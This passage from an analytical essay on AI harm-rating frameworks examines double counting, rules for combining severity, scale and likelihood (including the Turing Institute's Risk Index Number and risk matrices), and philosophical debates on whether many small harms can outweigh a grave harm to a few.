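- 1.0 for the general public
- 1.2 for vulnerable groups, or people who work directly with them

The mental harm levels depend on what it takes to recover. Distress that a user can overcome without outside help is level 1, and severe damage that requires professional treatment is level 3. Suppose a cruel reply from a chatbot upsets a healthy adult for an afternoon but leaves a depressed teenager needing professional treatment. The teenager's vulnerability has already raised the harm from 1 to 3. If the chatbot is for teenagers with depression, the multiplier raises it again, from 3 to 3.6.

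That last step largely counts the same fact twice if the 3 describes a depressed teenager, but if it describes an average user, the extra 20% roughly corrects for an audience that would suffer more. A defender could also argue that the multiplier represents how often vulnerable people will encounter the fault, which is closer to likelihood than to severity. The calculator doesn't specify whose recovery to rate, so AIRA allows double counting but doesn't require it.

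A second problem matters more for small groups. The multiplier combines the audience's size with its vulnerability, and these can push the rating in opposite directions. A chatbot for 30 patients on one psychiatric ward fits both "small, closed group" (0.8) and "vulnerable groups" (1.2). An assessor who picks the first option rates the harm a third lower than one who picks the second, and lower than if the same tool were open to everyone.

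Other methods also allow double counting. In the Council of Europe's HUDERIA, victims' vulnerability can affect both scale and, at an early stage, scope. A team that turned scale and scope into numbers and multiplied them could count vulnerability twice.

### Change one fact and see what moves

An assessor can check any framework for double counting without knowing its theory:

1. Describe one harm in plain facts: how many people it affects, what happens to each of them, how likely it is for each, and who they are.
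2. Score every input.
3. Change a single fact. For example, make it ten times as many people, but leave each person's injury and risk the same.
4. Score every input again and count how many moved.

If a fact changes only one input, the framework counts it once. If it changes two or more, the assessor needs to check whether those inputs represent the same concern.

| Fact changed | Framework | Inputs that move |
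|---|---|---|
| Ten times as many people | 2026 survey anchors plus a separate scale score | Severity (often) and scale |
| Ten times as many people | Mantelero's model, with gravity rated for one person | Exposure only |
| Chatbot redesigned for vulnerable users | AIRA calculator | Audience multiplier, and mental harm if the assessor rates a typical user |
| Community breaks up after the same evictions | Separate scores for individuals and group | Group score, plus any new losses to individuals |

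The check is most useful for frameworks with many layers. *CORTEX* (Muhammad, Yow and colleagues, 2025) multiplies likelihood by impact using an exponential, risk-averse function, then adjusts for contextual sensitivity, governance tier, technical exposure, deployment risk and residual risk. Suppose an assessor rescores a shop's model for use in a welfare office. The impact rises because people can now lose their income. Contextual sensitivity, governance tier and deployment risk might also rise for much the same reason. If each of those three raised the score by 20% in turn, together they would raise it by 73%, on top of the change in impact. Muhammad and colleagues intend every modifier to be traceable, which would at least let an outsider see the double counting.

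When two inputs move together, they may be counting the same harm twice, but not necessarily. The UK manual gives the example of a drug company that scores new compounds on commercial value and on unmet medical need. These criteria look like the same thing because a widespread and serious disease means both more need and more sales. To test this, the company imagines two compounds that would cost the same to develop and earn the same return, but differ in how much medical need they meet. If it still prefers the one that meets more need, it cares about something besides money and can keep both criteria.

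The same question applies to vulnerability. Suppose two people suffer equally from a wrongful decision, counting every consequence, but one was much worse off beforehand. An assessor who would still help that person first has a reason to weight vulnerability separately, but if the assessor has no preference, per-person severity already covers it. According to the manual, nobody can judge double counting objectively, because it depends on what the organisation values.

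Two scores can rise and fall together without counting the same harm twice. For example, people who lose their homes often become depressed, but losing a home and becoming depressed are separate harms. Marttunen and colleagues use correlations to look for overlapping objectives, which is a reasonable way to find possible overlaps, but Marsh and colleagues warn against confusing overlap with correlation.

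Adding scores can also mislead when the importance of one criterion depends on another, a fault that is easy to mistake for double counting. Marsh, Thokala and colleagues (2018), in *Incorporating MCDA into HTA*, describe a project in Ghana that ranked 26 health interventions. Its criteria included the severity of the disease, the number of people who might benefit, cost-effectiveness, and whether the intervention targeted a vulnerable population. They object that severity and cost-effectiveness are not independent, because how much a health gain matters may depend on how ill the patients are, which a simple sum can't express. An AI framework that adds severity to scale has a similar problem, because the sum treats reach as bad in itself. A change that reaches 2 million people and hurts none of them still gets points for its reach, even if each person is counted only once.

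### Removing overlap can also undercount

Deleting or merging overlapping inputs can reduce double counting, but it can also remove real harms. Marttunen and colleagues cite research on "splitting bias", in which splitting an objective in two increases the weight people give it and merging it with another reduces that weight, even though the information is the same. If a designer merges "loss of home" and "psychological distress" into "harm to the family", raters may give the merged item less weight than they gave the two separately. The merged item is also harder to measure, because one number has to cover both poor housing and a mental breakdown.

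People may also stop supporting a framework if it leaves out inputs they consider important. *Adaptation and Evaluation of a Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis Model for Lyme Disease* describes a Swiss model with three related criteria for effectiveness: lower risk from ticks, fewer cases of Lyme disease, and fewer cases in which the disease spreads through the body. Including all three may have inflated the importance of effectiveness, but removing criteria people value can make a model less representative and less useful to decision-makers. The paper's alternative is to set the weight of the whole category to reflect its importance. If effectiveness has 40% of the weight, its three criteria share that 40%, and adding a fourth doesn't increase it.

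Rating every incident on its own can also undercount harm. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) uses the example of non-consensual deepfake images made with the chatbot Grok. A single image might rate 2 or 3 for severity, but millions of them taken together reach 4 or 5. Gomez and colleagues' ratings stopped at 3, so the exact level is open to dispute. Rating the images as a group is legitimate, provided nobody then multiplies the group's rating by the number of images or adds the images' individual ratings to it.

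EU rules under the Digital Operational Resilience Act already require banks and other financial firms to combine related technology incidents that share a root cause. A similar rule for welfare agencies would combine Case A's 60 closed fraud files, which all stem from the same faulty model, into one incident with 240 victims.

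## Which combining rules count each person once?

An assessor who has removed the overlaps has three separate inputs: the number of people harmed (N), how badly each is harmed (s), and each person's chance of suffering the harm (p). A combining rule turns these into a ranking. Several rules count each person exactly once, but some of them rank Case A (60 evicted families) above Case B (2 million overcharged shoppers) and others do not.

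The EU's AI Act defines risk as the "combination" of probability and severity but doesn't specify how to combine them. Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026), in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*, find that neither the Act's impact assessment nor the Commission's recent guidelines give a method for calculating risk. They warn of "risk hacking", in which a company picks whichever interpretation puts its system in a lower risk class.

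### Multiplication

The most familiar rule multiplies the inputs:

expected harm = N × s × p

If a system could cause several harms, the assessor calculates the product for each and adds the results. Multiplication counts each person once as long as s describes a single victim, because ten times as many victims then produce ten times the harm.

Cases A and B are equally likely, so p cancels out. Case A ranks first only if 240 × s(A) is greater than 2,000,000 × s(B), which means that the harm to each family member must be more than 8,333 times as bad as losing $5. The lost money alone is 750 times as bad, so the eviction and the false accusation would have to make each person's total harm about 11 times as bad as the lost money alone. That is equivalent to losing more than $41,667 a person, or about $167,000 for a family of four. People would disagree about whether losing a home is that bad.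 Multiplication can therefore rank a small group first, but the result depends on how severe someone judges each harm to be.

Many severity scales are too narrow to express such a rate. On a scale of 1 to 5, the worst harm can count for only five times the mildest. If an assessor multiplies the level by the actual number of victims, 240 people at level 5 score 1,200, so a level 1 harm to 1,201 people ranks higher, even if all 240 died. The Polish Register of Shipping uses a wider scale, on which 100 minor injuries or 10 severe ones equal one fatality. At that rate, 240 deaths rank below 24,001 minor injuries. The rate may suit ships, where the scale covers only injuries, but a scale that also includes the loss of $5 needs a much wider range.

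One way to stretch the ratio of 750 is to raise each person's loss to a power. A power of 1.37 increases the ratio to about 8,700, which is just enough to put Case A first. *Optimizing Ethical Risk Reduction for Medical Intelligent Systems with Constraint Programming* (2025) lists a quadratic formula among the options for medical AI because it gives severity more weight than a plain average does. The power has to apply to each person's loss before the losses are added. If an assessor squares the total losses instead, Case B's lead over Case A grows from a factor of 11 to a factor of 123.

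Gasiola and colleagues point out that multiplication can rate an extreme harm as a minimal risk if its probability is very low. The same is true of an extreme harm to very few people, since a small number of people (N) lowers the product just as a small probability (p) does.

### Adding logarithms

Some frameworks add scores because addition seems gentler on small groups. If the scores are logarithms, it makes no difference to the ranking:

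log(N × s × p) = log N + log s + log p

A logarithm rises whenever the number inside it rises, so the harm with the larger product also has the larger sum. Suppose losing a home is 10,000 times as bad as losing $5, and leave out the equal probabilities:

| | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|
| Number affected (logarithm) | 240 (2.38) | 2,000,000 (6.30) |
| Per-person severity (logarithm) | 10,000 (4) | 1 (0) |
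| Product | 2,400,000 | 2,000,000 |
| Sum of logarithms | 6.38 | 6.30 |

Case A ranks first by both product and sum. If losing a home is only 5,000 times as bad, Case A's product falls to 1.2 million and its sum to 6.08, and it ranks second by both.

The UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Risk Matrices* includes a matrix of this kind from the International Maritime Organization, which adds a severity index to a frequency index and treats the sum as the logarithm of risk. But when each band covers a tenfold range, risks in the same cell can differ by a factor of 100, so a matrix like this couldn't reliably separate two products as close as 2.4 million and 2 million.

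Logarithms also make it harder to add harms up. The Ministry of Defence warns of "accident splitting", in which an analyst lists one safety problem as several accidents, each with a lower apparent risk. Splitting Case A into 60 family files gives 60 products of 40,000, which still add up to 2.4 million. On a logarithmic scale, each file scores 4.6 and looks trivial beside Case B's 6.3. Adding the 60 scores gives 276, which is meaningless.

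### The Turing Institute's weighted sum

HUDERIA, the Council of Europe's method, grew out of a proposal from the Alan Turing Institute that did contain a formula. Leslie, Burr and colleagues (2021), in *Human Rights, Democracy, and the Rule of Law Assurance Framework*, give each potential harm a Risk Index Number (RIN):

RIN = gravity + number affected + likelihood

| Input | Scores |
|---|---|
| Gravity | Moderate or minor 1, serious 2, critical 3, catastrophic 4 |
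| Number affected | Up to 10,000 people 0.5, up to 100,000 people 1, up to 1 million people 1.5, more than 1 million people 2 |
| Likelihood | Unlikely 1, possible 2, likely 3, very likely 4 |

The score ranges from 2.5 to 10. Scores up to 5 are low risk, 5.5 to 6 are moderate, 6.5 to 7.5 are high, and 8 or more are very high.

The gravity of Case A depends on how long the damage lasts. "Critical" harm degrades people's dignity, autonomy or integrity in a significant and enduring way, while "serious" harm does so temporarily. If both cases are "likely", the scores are:

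| | Gravity | Number affected | Likelihood | RIN | Risk level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case A, lasting harm | 3 | 0.5 | 3 | 6.5 | High |
| Case B | 1 | 2 | 3 | 6 | Moderate |
| Case A, temporary harm | 2 | 0.5 | 3 | 5.5 | Moderate |

The ranking therefore depends on whether the assessor expects the families to recover. A third answer is possible because "catastrophic" harm includes depriving an entire community of its welfare. If the 60 families made up most of their language minority, Case A could score 7.5.

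Leslie and colleagues rate this kind of case inconsistently. They describe a serious, likely harm from a system affecting up to 10,000 people as high risk, but their formula gives it a score of 5.5, which is moderate.

They deliberately give gravity and likelihood each double weight, arguing that both are essential to any calculation of risk, whereas the number of people is a "crucial but supplementary weight". They also follow the United Nations in treating severity as the predominant factor in human rights risk.

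Under these weights, if two harms are equally likely, one that is two gravity levels worse always ranks higher, because scores for the number of people affected differ by at most 1.5. A harm that is one level worse can rank below another only if the other is three bands higher for the number of people affected. Catastrophic harm never scores below 5.5, so it is at least a moderate risk however few people it threatens and however unlikely it is. But a minor harm that is very likely to reach more than a million people scores 7, which is high.

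Leslie and colleagues chose addition over multiplication partly because their categories are roughly logarithmic. A tenfold rise in the number of people adds half a point, so if the scales were exactly logarithmic, a full point would stand for a hundredfold rise. Two points of gravity would then make losing a home 10,000 times as bad as losing $5, which is more than the 8,333 times required in Case A. But one point of likelihood would make a "very likely" harm 100 times as probable as a "likely" one, so a "likely" harm could have at most a 1% chance. The RIN is therefore better understood as a set of chosen weights than as expected harm on a logarithmic scale.

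Leslie and colleagues avoid counting the number of people twice. They took their likelihood levels partly from *An evidence-based methodology for human rights impact assessment* (Mantelero and Esposito, 2021), which includes exposure in likelihood, but they left exposure out because the number of people has its own score. However, that score is based on how many people the whole system would affect, directly or indirectly, if the project grew as planned, so every harm from one system gets the same number score. If the welfare model checked 300,000 claimants, Case A would score 1.5 for number instead of 0.5, and 7.5 overall.

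This happens to protect small groups within a large system, because a harm to 240 claimants gets the same score for number of people as a harm to all 300,000. It protects them less when the system is small. A model that one town uses for 5,000 claimants gets the lowest score for number of people on every harm it causes.

Muhammad and colleagues use a longer weighted sum in CORTEX. It adds five modifiers to a core score that combines likelihood and impact. Each of these six terms runs from 0 to 1, and their weights add up to 1. A modifier with a weight of 0.1 can therefore change the final score by at most 0.1, which limits the error if it counts a fact that another term has already counted.

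### Can anyone add or multiply levels?

Multiplication and weighted sums both need numbers that measure something, while most severity levels only rank harms. Suppose a five-level matrix puts Case A at level 3 for per-person severity and level 2 for number affected, and Case B at levels 1 and 5. Krisper lists several common ways of numbering five levels, and the ranking depends on which one the designer happens to pick:

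| Numbers for the five levels | Case A | Case B | Ranks first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 3 × 2 = 6 | 1 × 5 = 5 | Case A |
| 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 | 2 × 1 = 2 | 0 × 4 = 0 | Case A |
| 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 | 4 × 2 = 8 | 1 × 16 = 16 | Case B |

All three numberings keep the levels in the same order, so an ordinal scale gives no reason to prefer one of them. The version that starts at 0 also counts any harm at the lowest severity level as zero, even if it affects the whole population.

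Weighting likelihood and consequence doesn't change the ranking if the rule multiplies them. *The Trouble With Risk Matrices* (Wall, 2011) describes a US Army matrix that supposedly weights likelihood by 0.4 and consequence by 0.6 before multiplying them, which would multiply every score by 0.24 and leave the order unchanged. (The numbers in the matrix are actually weighted sums. For example, the worst cell is 0.4 × 5 + 0.6 × 4 = 4.4.) Wall also argues, more broadly, that probability and outcome aren't enough to rank risks, because the ranking also depends on how strongly the decision-maker wants to avoid each outcome, and that a matrix hides this preference in its colours and scores.

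Cox showed in 2008 that a risk matrix can go badly wrong even when the underlying quantities are exact. A typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, for example less than 10%. Matrices perform even worse when severe hazards are rare and mild ones are common. *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?* (Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu, 2015) explains his example, a two-by-two matrix in which frequency equals a constant minus severity.

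Suppose severity and frequency each run from 0 to 1, with values above 0.5 counted as high, and consider hazards for which the two add up to 0.75. A hazard with severity 0.7 has frequency 0.05. The matrix rates it medium because its severity is high and its frequency is low, but its risk is only 0.7 × 0.05 = 0.035. A hazard with severity 0.4 has frequency 0.35. The matrix rates it low because both inputs are low, but its risk is 0.14, four times as great. Among hazards with this sum, every one rated medium has a smaller risk than every one rated low, so ranking them at random would be more accurate than using the matrix.

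Per-person severity and number affected could easily follow the same pattern, since a harm as severe as eviction usually affects fewer people than a small overcharge does. Cox's objection would then also apply to a matrix that combines the two.

Defenders of matrices have several replies. Levine (2012), in *Improving risk matrices*, recommends logarithmic axes, which separate hazards better when their risks cover a wide range. Vatanpour and colleagues tested the objection on 12 infections that blood transfusions might have spread in Canada. Frequency and severity had a strong negative correlation (−0.81), as the objection requires, but the real infections produced no reversal between the low and medium categories. The researchers found one only after generating four extra data points from a fitted curve. Two of these points, with risks of 0.21 and 0.5, were rated medium, while a real virus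 with an observed risk of 3 was rated low. They concluded that a matrix should inform decisions but not determine them.

Julian Talbot (2018), a practitioner, adds that the discussion a matrix prompts is sometimes more useful than the rating. Leslie and colleagues, who cite both Cox and Krisper, say they stress-tested their scores and that the result is provisional until the people affected have had a say. These are fair defences of a first screening, but weaker if an organisation stops there. Cox also noted that little research had rigorously tested whether matrices improve decisions.

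Cox's own standard for a good matrix also affects how harms to small groups are rated. As Krisper explains, Cox wants every risk in the top category to be greater than every risk in the bottom one, and risks within a category to be roughly equal. A small change in an input also shouldn't move a risk directly between the top and bottom categories. With three evenly spaced levels on each axis, only one colouring meets these requirements. It rates a risk "high" only where both inputs are at their highest, and rates everything in the lowest row or column "low". If the axes are per-person severity and number affected, the most severe harm to the fewest people must be rated "low".

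When risk is measured as N × s, with s on a fixed scale, it is small whenever N is close to zero, even if the harm is severe. A matrix can therefore be consistent in Cox's sense and still be unacceptable to someone who thinks grave harms deserve priority no matter how few people they affect.

### What addition assumes

Even if the numbers are sound, weighted sums also require what decision analysts call preferential independence. This means that how an assessor trades off two inputs must not depend on the level of a third.

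Suppose an assessor has to decide whether to deal first with a likely minor harm or an unlikely grave one. If ten scattered people are at risk, the assessor starts with the minor harm. If a whole small village is at risk, the assessor starts with the grave harm, because it would also destroy the community. Both choices are reasonable, but no fixed scores for gravity, number and likelihood can produce both. If the scores are added, the number of people at risk adds the same points to both harms, so it can't change their order.

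Expected harm has the same limitation, because multiplying both options by the same number of people doesn't change their order. One remedy is to list the destruction of the village as a separate harm, with its own severity and likelihood. Other remedies avoid using a single formula in which any input can offset any other.

### The worst dimension

An assessor can take the highest level that a harm reaches on any input:

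rating = the highest of (severity level, number level, irreversibility level)

If the overall rating is the highest input score, a low score on one input can't pull down a high score on another. The 2026 expert survey used a similar rule across kinds of harm, and Leslie and colleagues let a project's highest RIN determine how thoroughly the team must manage its risks.

The rule rates Case B above Case A if number affected is one of the inputs, even though it seems designed for cases like A. On the Turing Institute's four levels, Case A is level 3 for gravity and level 1 for number, so it rates 3. Case B is level 1 for gravity and level 4 for number, so it rates 4. The rule ignores the lower level in each case, so it disregards both how few people were evicted and how little each overcharged person lost. The United Nations test is less prone to this problem because it filters out harms as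 slight as a $5 loss.

If the rating left out the number of people harmed, Case A would get a 3 and Case B a 1, but the evictions would get the same rating whether the model made 60 families homeless or 60,000.

### Floor rules

A floor rule keeps the ordinary rating but guarantees a minimum for grave harm:

rating = the higher of (ordinary rating, floor for that level of per-person severity)

Under the 2026 survey's anchors, Case A rated 2 or 3 and Case B rated 3. Case A would rank first if losing a home guaranteed a rating of at least 4, but a minimum of 3 would only guarantee a tie.

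The floor also has to apply to the final rating, not just to severity. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) describes a matrix in which a single death is enough for severity level 5, as is more than $10 million in financial damage. The final rating has no such floor. It is severity multiplied by likelihood, so a death with a chance of less than 1% scores 5 (5 × 1), the same as a mild inconvenience with a chance of more than 90% (1 × 5).

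The $10 million threshold also makes the rating depend on how many people are harmed. Case B's losses total exactly $10 million, so one more shopper would raise it to the top severity level. Case A would stay below that level because it has no deaths and only $900,000 in losses.

The British health service's severity criteria, as Vatanpour and colleagues adapted them, have a similar top level. An incident qualifies if it leads to even one death, causes multiple permanent injuries, or affects a large number of patients.

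Floors can put too many cases in the top level. Suppose a welfare ministry records 5,000 wrongful decisions a year, and 400 of them cause somebody to lose a home. If every lost home gets the top rating, those 400 cases rank equally with a fault that evicted 10,000 people, and the ministry needs another rule to decide which to investigate first. If the floor applies whenever a grave harm is possible, nearly every medical system will reach it, because some chain of errors could end in a death.

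Requiring a minimum likelihood would keep the numbers down but would again leave out rare disasters. Leslie and colleagues use a milder safeguard. When a harm rates moderate or high even though the team considers it unlikely, they ask the team to confirm the low likelihood with experts and the people affected.

### Severity first, numbers second

Another way to keep many small harms from outweighing a grave one is to rank by per-person severity alone and use the number of people only to break ties, just as alphabetical order uses the second letter only when the first letters match. Case A ranks first because losing a home is worse than losing $5. A thousand evictions would rank above 60 because the harm to each person is equally severe.

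The drawback is that the number of people affected matters only when harms tie in severity. One eviction would outrank a fault that took $500 from each of 2 million people, as long as the assessor put the $500 loss one level lower. Finer severity levels also make ties less common. With four levels, many harms tie and the headcount often decides. If the assessor measures severity to the dollar, ties almost disappear, and one person who loses $3,751 outranks 240 people who lose $3,750 each.

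The RIN is close to this rule. Its scores for the number of people affected differ by at most 1.5 points. If each gravity level were worth two points instead of one, the number of people would affect the ranking of two equally likely harms only when they were equally grave.

A framework also has to set when likelihood is considered. Gasiola and colleagues describe a "severity-first" approach, in which a regulator sets a threshold for severity and estimates probability only for the systems above it. They argue that the AI Act implicitly works this way. The Act bans police from using real-time biometric identification in public places, with some exceptions, because the practice interferes so severely with rights. The ban doesn't depend on a prior estimate of how probable the harm is. Probability is considered at a later step for some other systems, which companies can take off the high-risk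 list if they show that the risk is not significant.

Starting from probability would select different systems than starting from severity, because a regulator who first discarded everything improbable would never assess the severity of a rare disaster. But starting from severity helps small groups only if severity is measured per person. Gasiola and colleagues note that measuring severity may involve tracing effects on millions of people, in which case the number of people affected is already part of the first step.

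### Shares instead of headcounts

The Danish Institute for Human Rights looks at the share of a group that a harm reaches. An assessor could put that share into the multiplication rule in place of the headcount:

rating = (N ÷ size of the group) × s × p

For Case B, take the group to be a country of 60 million people, so that the 2 million shoppers are 3.3% of it. For Case A, the result depends on how many people in the area speak the minority language:

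| Speakers in the area | Share harmed in Case A | Case A ranks first if each person loses more than |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | 60% | $0.28 |
| 2,000 | 12% | $1.39 |
| 20,000 | 1.2% | $13.89 |

To outrank a $5 loss to each of 2 million shoppers, each family member's loss had to be worth more than $41,667 with a headcount, but only a few cents or a few dollars with shares. If there were only 400 speakers and the agency had underpaid 240 of them by 30 cents each, the underpayment would still outrank the shoppers' losses with shares.

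The formula counts each person once but gives more weight to people in smaller groups. One member of a group of 400 has as much weight as 150,000 people in a country of 60 million. This is a strong reason to report the share next to the headcount instead of multiplying the share into a score.

### Leaving the profile unmerged

The last option is not to combine the inputs. Microsoft's harms-modelling template keeps severity, scale, probability and frequency in separate columns. Microsoft calls harms modelling an informal framework, and its *Foundations of assessing harm* describes it as a qualitative way to understand how large a harm could be, ideally done by the team together.

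A profile ranks two harms only if one is at least as bad in every column and worse in at least one. For example, 60 evictions rank above 30 similar evictions that are equally likely. The profile doesn't rank Cases A and B, because Case A is worse on severity and Case B is worse on scale. It also can't count anyone twice, because it doesn't add or multiply the entries. If scale and frequency overlap, the reader sees two similar entries instead of an inflated score.

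In practice, the template combines its four columns into a fifth, "potential", which rates each type of harm low, moderate or high. The completed example rates privacy loss high and economic loss low, but the template has no formula for deriving these ratings from the other four columns. A team that rated the evictions' potential low because they affected only 240 people would be using a combining rule without writing it down.

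Microsoft's *Identify potential harms* says that setting priorities "can be subjective". Its example is a cooking assistant that might give out a recipe for a lethal poison or give wrong cooking times that make people ill. The poison recipe has the higher impact, but wrong cooking times are probably much more frequent. Two teams could therefore fill in the four columns identically and still disagree about which fault to fix first. An outsider could at least see that they disagreed only about the weights.

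### The rules side by side

The table assumes that both cases are equally likely. For rules that use the Turing Institute's levels, it also assumes that the harm to the families is lasting (gravity 3).

| Rule | Formula | How each person counts | Case A against Case B | What the rule loses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplication | N × s × p | Once | A first only if its per-person harm is more than 8,333 times as bad | Grave harms that are rare or affect few people can look minimal |
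| Adding logarithms | log N + log s + log p | Once | Same as multiplication | Precision, if the scores are bands, and simple totals |
| Risk Index Number | Gravity + number affected + likelihood | Once, in wide bands and at half weight | A first, 6.5 to 6 (B first if A's gravity is 2) | Differences within a band, such as 1 person against 10,000 |
| Worst dimension | Highest level on any input | Only if number is the highest level | B first, 4 to 3 (A first if number is left out) | Everything below the highest level |
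| Floor rule | Higher of the ordinary rating and the floor | As in the ordinary rating, unless the floor applies | A first if the floor is above B's rating | Order among grave harms, which can flood the top level |
| Severity first | Rank by s, then by N | Only in ties | A first | Very large numbers of slightly less severe harms |
| Share of a group | (N ÷ group size) × s × p | Once, but for more in a small group | A first, even for far smaller losses | The total amount of harm |
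| Unmerged profile | None | Once, in a separate column | No ranking | A definite order, which is left to judgment |

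## Can many small harms outweigh a grave harm to a few?

Rules that count every person exactly once still differ on whether Case A, in which 60 families lost their homes, is worse than Case B, in which 2 million shoppers lost $5 each. The difference is moral and concerns whether small losses to many people can add up to something worse than a great loss to a few. Philosophers have argued about this since at least the 1970s, mostly with examples about deaths and headaches.

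Voorhoeve (2015), in *Why One Should Count only Claims with which One Can Sympathize*, imagines a health manager who can fund only one of two programmes. One saves a young adult from dying of appendicitis. The other prevents some number of cases of paraplegia or, in a second version, some number of mild headaches that last a day. An online survey asked 532 people, mostly philosophy students and subscribers to a philosophy mailing list, whether any number would be large enough to outweigh the death:

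| Answer | Share |
|---|---|
| Enough paraplegias would, but no number of headaches | 63.9% |
| Neither would | 31.2% |
| Enough of either would | 4.1% |
| Enough headaches would, but no number of paraplegias | 0.8% |

Voorhoeve warns that the sample doesn't represent the public, or probably even philosophers. Still, the multiplication rule gives the answer that only 4.1% chose.

### Adding up every harm

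Norcross (1997), in *Comparing Harms*, defends the unpopular view that some finite number of hour-long minor headaches is worse than one early death. A consequentialist, who judges acts by their results, would then have to permit killing an innocent person to prevent that many headaches. An assessor who only wants to rank harms can accept the comparison without accepting that the killing is permissible. Tomlin (2017), in *On Limited Aggregation*, similarly points out that someone can believe in saving the larger group and still believe in rights that forbid killing for its sake.

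Norcross builds the argument in small steps:

1. A mild ankle sprain is worse than a mild headache, but one sprain is not worse than billions of headaches. Enough headaches therefore outweigh a sprain.
2. In the same way, enough sprains outweigh a broken ankle.
3. The steps continue through worse and worse injuries, until enough severe mutilations outweigh one death.
4. "Worse than" is transitive: if X is worse than Y and Y is worse than Z, then X is worse than Z. Enough headaches are therefore worse than one death.

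Anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject a step or give up transitivity. The most likely step to reject is the last one before death, but rejecting it means holding that one death is worse than the severe mutilation of every sentient being in the universe. Giving up transitivity can leave a person with no best option. Norcross imagines the driver of a runaway trolley who can choose between one death, a million broken legs and ten billion headaches. If the death is better than the broken legs, the broken legs are better than the headaches, and the headaches are better than the death, then whatever the driver chooses, another option was better.

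The same steps lead from Case B to Case A. Losses of $50, $500 and a month's rent fall between losing $5 and losing a home, and it is hard to name the amount at which the number of people harmed stops mattering.

However, even if every harm can be outweighed by enough instances of a slightly smaller one, the steps might never reach a harm as severe as death, just as the sequence ½, ¾, ⅞, … keeps rising but never reaches 1. A defender of the argument therefore has to name actual harms from the minor harm up to death and get agreement on each comparison.

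Norcross also argues that most people already trade lives for convenience. A national speed limit of 50 miles per hour in the United States would almost certainly save many lives a year, yet few people think the government is obliged to impose one. He considers several differences between the speed limit and headache cases and rejects them all. One is that drivers may accept the risks of the road, but the victims also include children and people who die from the extra air pollution. Another is that the government merely lets people die, but he argues that this can be wrong too. If Fred is rushing to catch a train with the only cure for a town's headaches and passes a drowning baby, it seems wrong for him to leave the baby, even though he would only be letting it die.

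Carlson (2008), in *Aggregating harms*, replies that the main argument depends on a false assumption and that the analogy is dubious. One difference that matters for small groups is that most people put at risk by a faster road also get to drive on it, whereas the families in Case A got nothing in return for losing their homes.

Norcross (1998) argues in *Great harms from small benefits grow* that one death is better than exposing five million people to a one-in-a-million risk of death each, which would kill five of them on average. Most people would also take a risk that small to escape a day-long headache, as they may do when they drive to a pharmacy. If both judgments are right, one death is better than five million headaches. But the second judgment is about people who take a risk to relieve their own pain, and it doesn't show that they may pass the whole risk to somebody else.

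The main objection to full aggregation is that enough small harms can outrank any harm to a few people, however grave. If losing a home were a million times as bad as losing $5, Case B would still rank first once the shopping assistant had overcharged more than 240 million people. Voorhoeve describes a similar result in Oregon in 1990, when officials ranked treatments for Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes. Based on cost-effectiveness, they recommended ranking tooth capping above treatment for deadly appendicitis, which outraged the public.

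Norcross would answer that intuitions about huge numbers are unreliable. The philosopher Larry Temkin had claimed that two years of torture is worse than a mild discomfort such as a hangnail, however long the discomfort lasts. Norcross examines an example in which a life lasts 32 million years, so two years is proportionally the same as 2.6 minutes in a life of 80 years. His warning is fair for extreme cases, but people can imagine 2 million shoppers and 60 families.

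### Extra weight for the worst off

Equity weighting keeps the addition but gives more weight to harms that fall on people who are already badly off. The philosophical view behind it is prioritarianism, which holds that improving a life matters more the worse that life is. Each harm is multiplied by a weight, w, before it goes into the total:

weighted harm = w × N × s × p

The shoppers in Case B lost 11.1 times as much money as the families in Case A, so Case A ranks first if the families' losses get a weight above 11.1. One simple scheme weights losses in inverse proportion to income. If the families had a tenth of the shoppers' income, their $900,000 loss would count as $9 million, just short of the shoppers' $10 million. If they had a twelfth, it would count as $10.8 million and Case A would rank first.

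But a weight only raises the number of small harms needed to outweigh a grave one. If the assistant had overcharged 20 million people, the families' losses would need a weight of more than 111 to outweigh the overcharges. Voorhoeve points out that under standard prioritarian views, enough headaches still outweigh a death. An infinite weight would prevent that, but it would turn the rule into "maximin", which gives absolute priority to the worst-off person. A manager who followed maximin would save one person from death rather than a million from paraplegia.

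### "Worse for whom?"

Taurek (1977), in *Should the Numbers Count?*, rejects adding up harms across different people. Suppose someone owns a dose of a life-saving drug. A man named David needs all of it to survive, and five other people need a fifth each. Most people would save the five. If all six were strangers, Taurek would flip a coin to give each of them an even chance of living. He would do the same for fifty people against one.

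Taurek argues that anyone who calls five deaths worse than one has to explain for whom they are worse. They are not worse for David. None of the five loses more by dying than David would, and the loss to each is no greater because four others die too. Taurek applies the same reasoning to pain, writing that "suffering is not additive in this way": if many people each have a minor headache, no one experiences a migraine as a result.

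On this view, nobody suffered the $10 million loss in Case B, because no shopper lost more than $5.

Taurek's paper does not defend always preventing the gravest harm, though. He explicitly declines to argue that the person in greater pain must come first, and thinks it could be permissible to save one stranger's arm instead of another stranger's life. The coin toss is also somewhat less central to the paper than its fame suggests. *Numbers Scepticism, Equal Chances and Pluralism* (Lang and Lawlor, 2016) finds that he defends something weaker than the rule usually attributed to him, that everyone must get an equal chance of rescue.

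The obvious objection to the coin toss is that it becomes absurd when one group is far larger than the other. Sanders applies it to a choice between one person and ten billion. A regulator who followed the same logic would have no reason to repair a model that had caused 60,000 family evictions before one that had caused 60. Tomlin quotes a more precise objection from the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, that a principle that doesn't require saving the larger group fails to give each person's claim "the same moral force". If one life against one life is a tie, and adding a second person to one side doesn't break it, that person's claim seems to have counted for nothing.

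Taurek does let numbers count in one kind of case that matters for public bodies. A volcano threatens an island with many people at its north end and a few at its south end, and the coast guard has one ship. The ship belongs to all the islanders, so its captain has to follow a policy that they could all have accepted in advance. If nobody knew where they would be during an eruption, they could all agree to save the larger group, because that policy would give each person the best chance of rescue.

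The agreement no longer holds if the same few people always live in the south. They know the policy will send the ship north, so it doesn't give their safety equal weight. A welfare agency is more like the coast guard than like the private owner of a drug, and a language minority is in much the same position as the southerners. Its members know in advance that a rule based on headcounts will rank errors affecting only them near the bottom. The argument from prior agreement therefore supports counting heads when anyone might be in the smaller group, but much less when everyone already knows who will be.

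### One person's claim against another's

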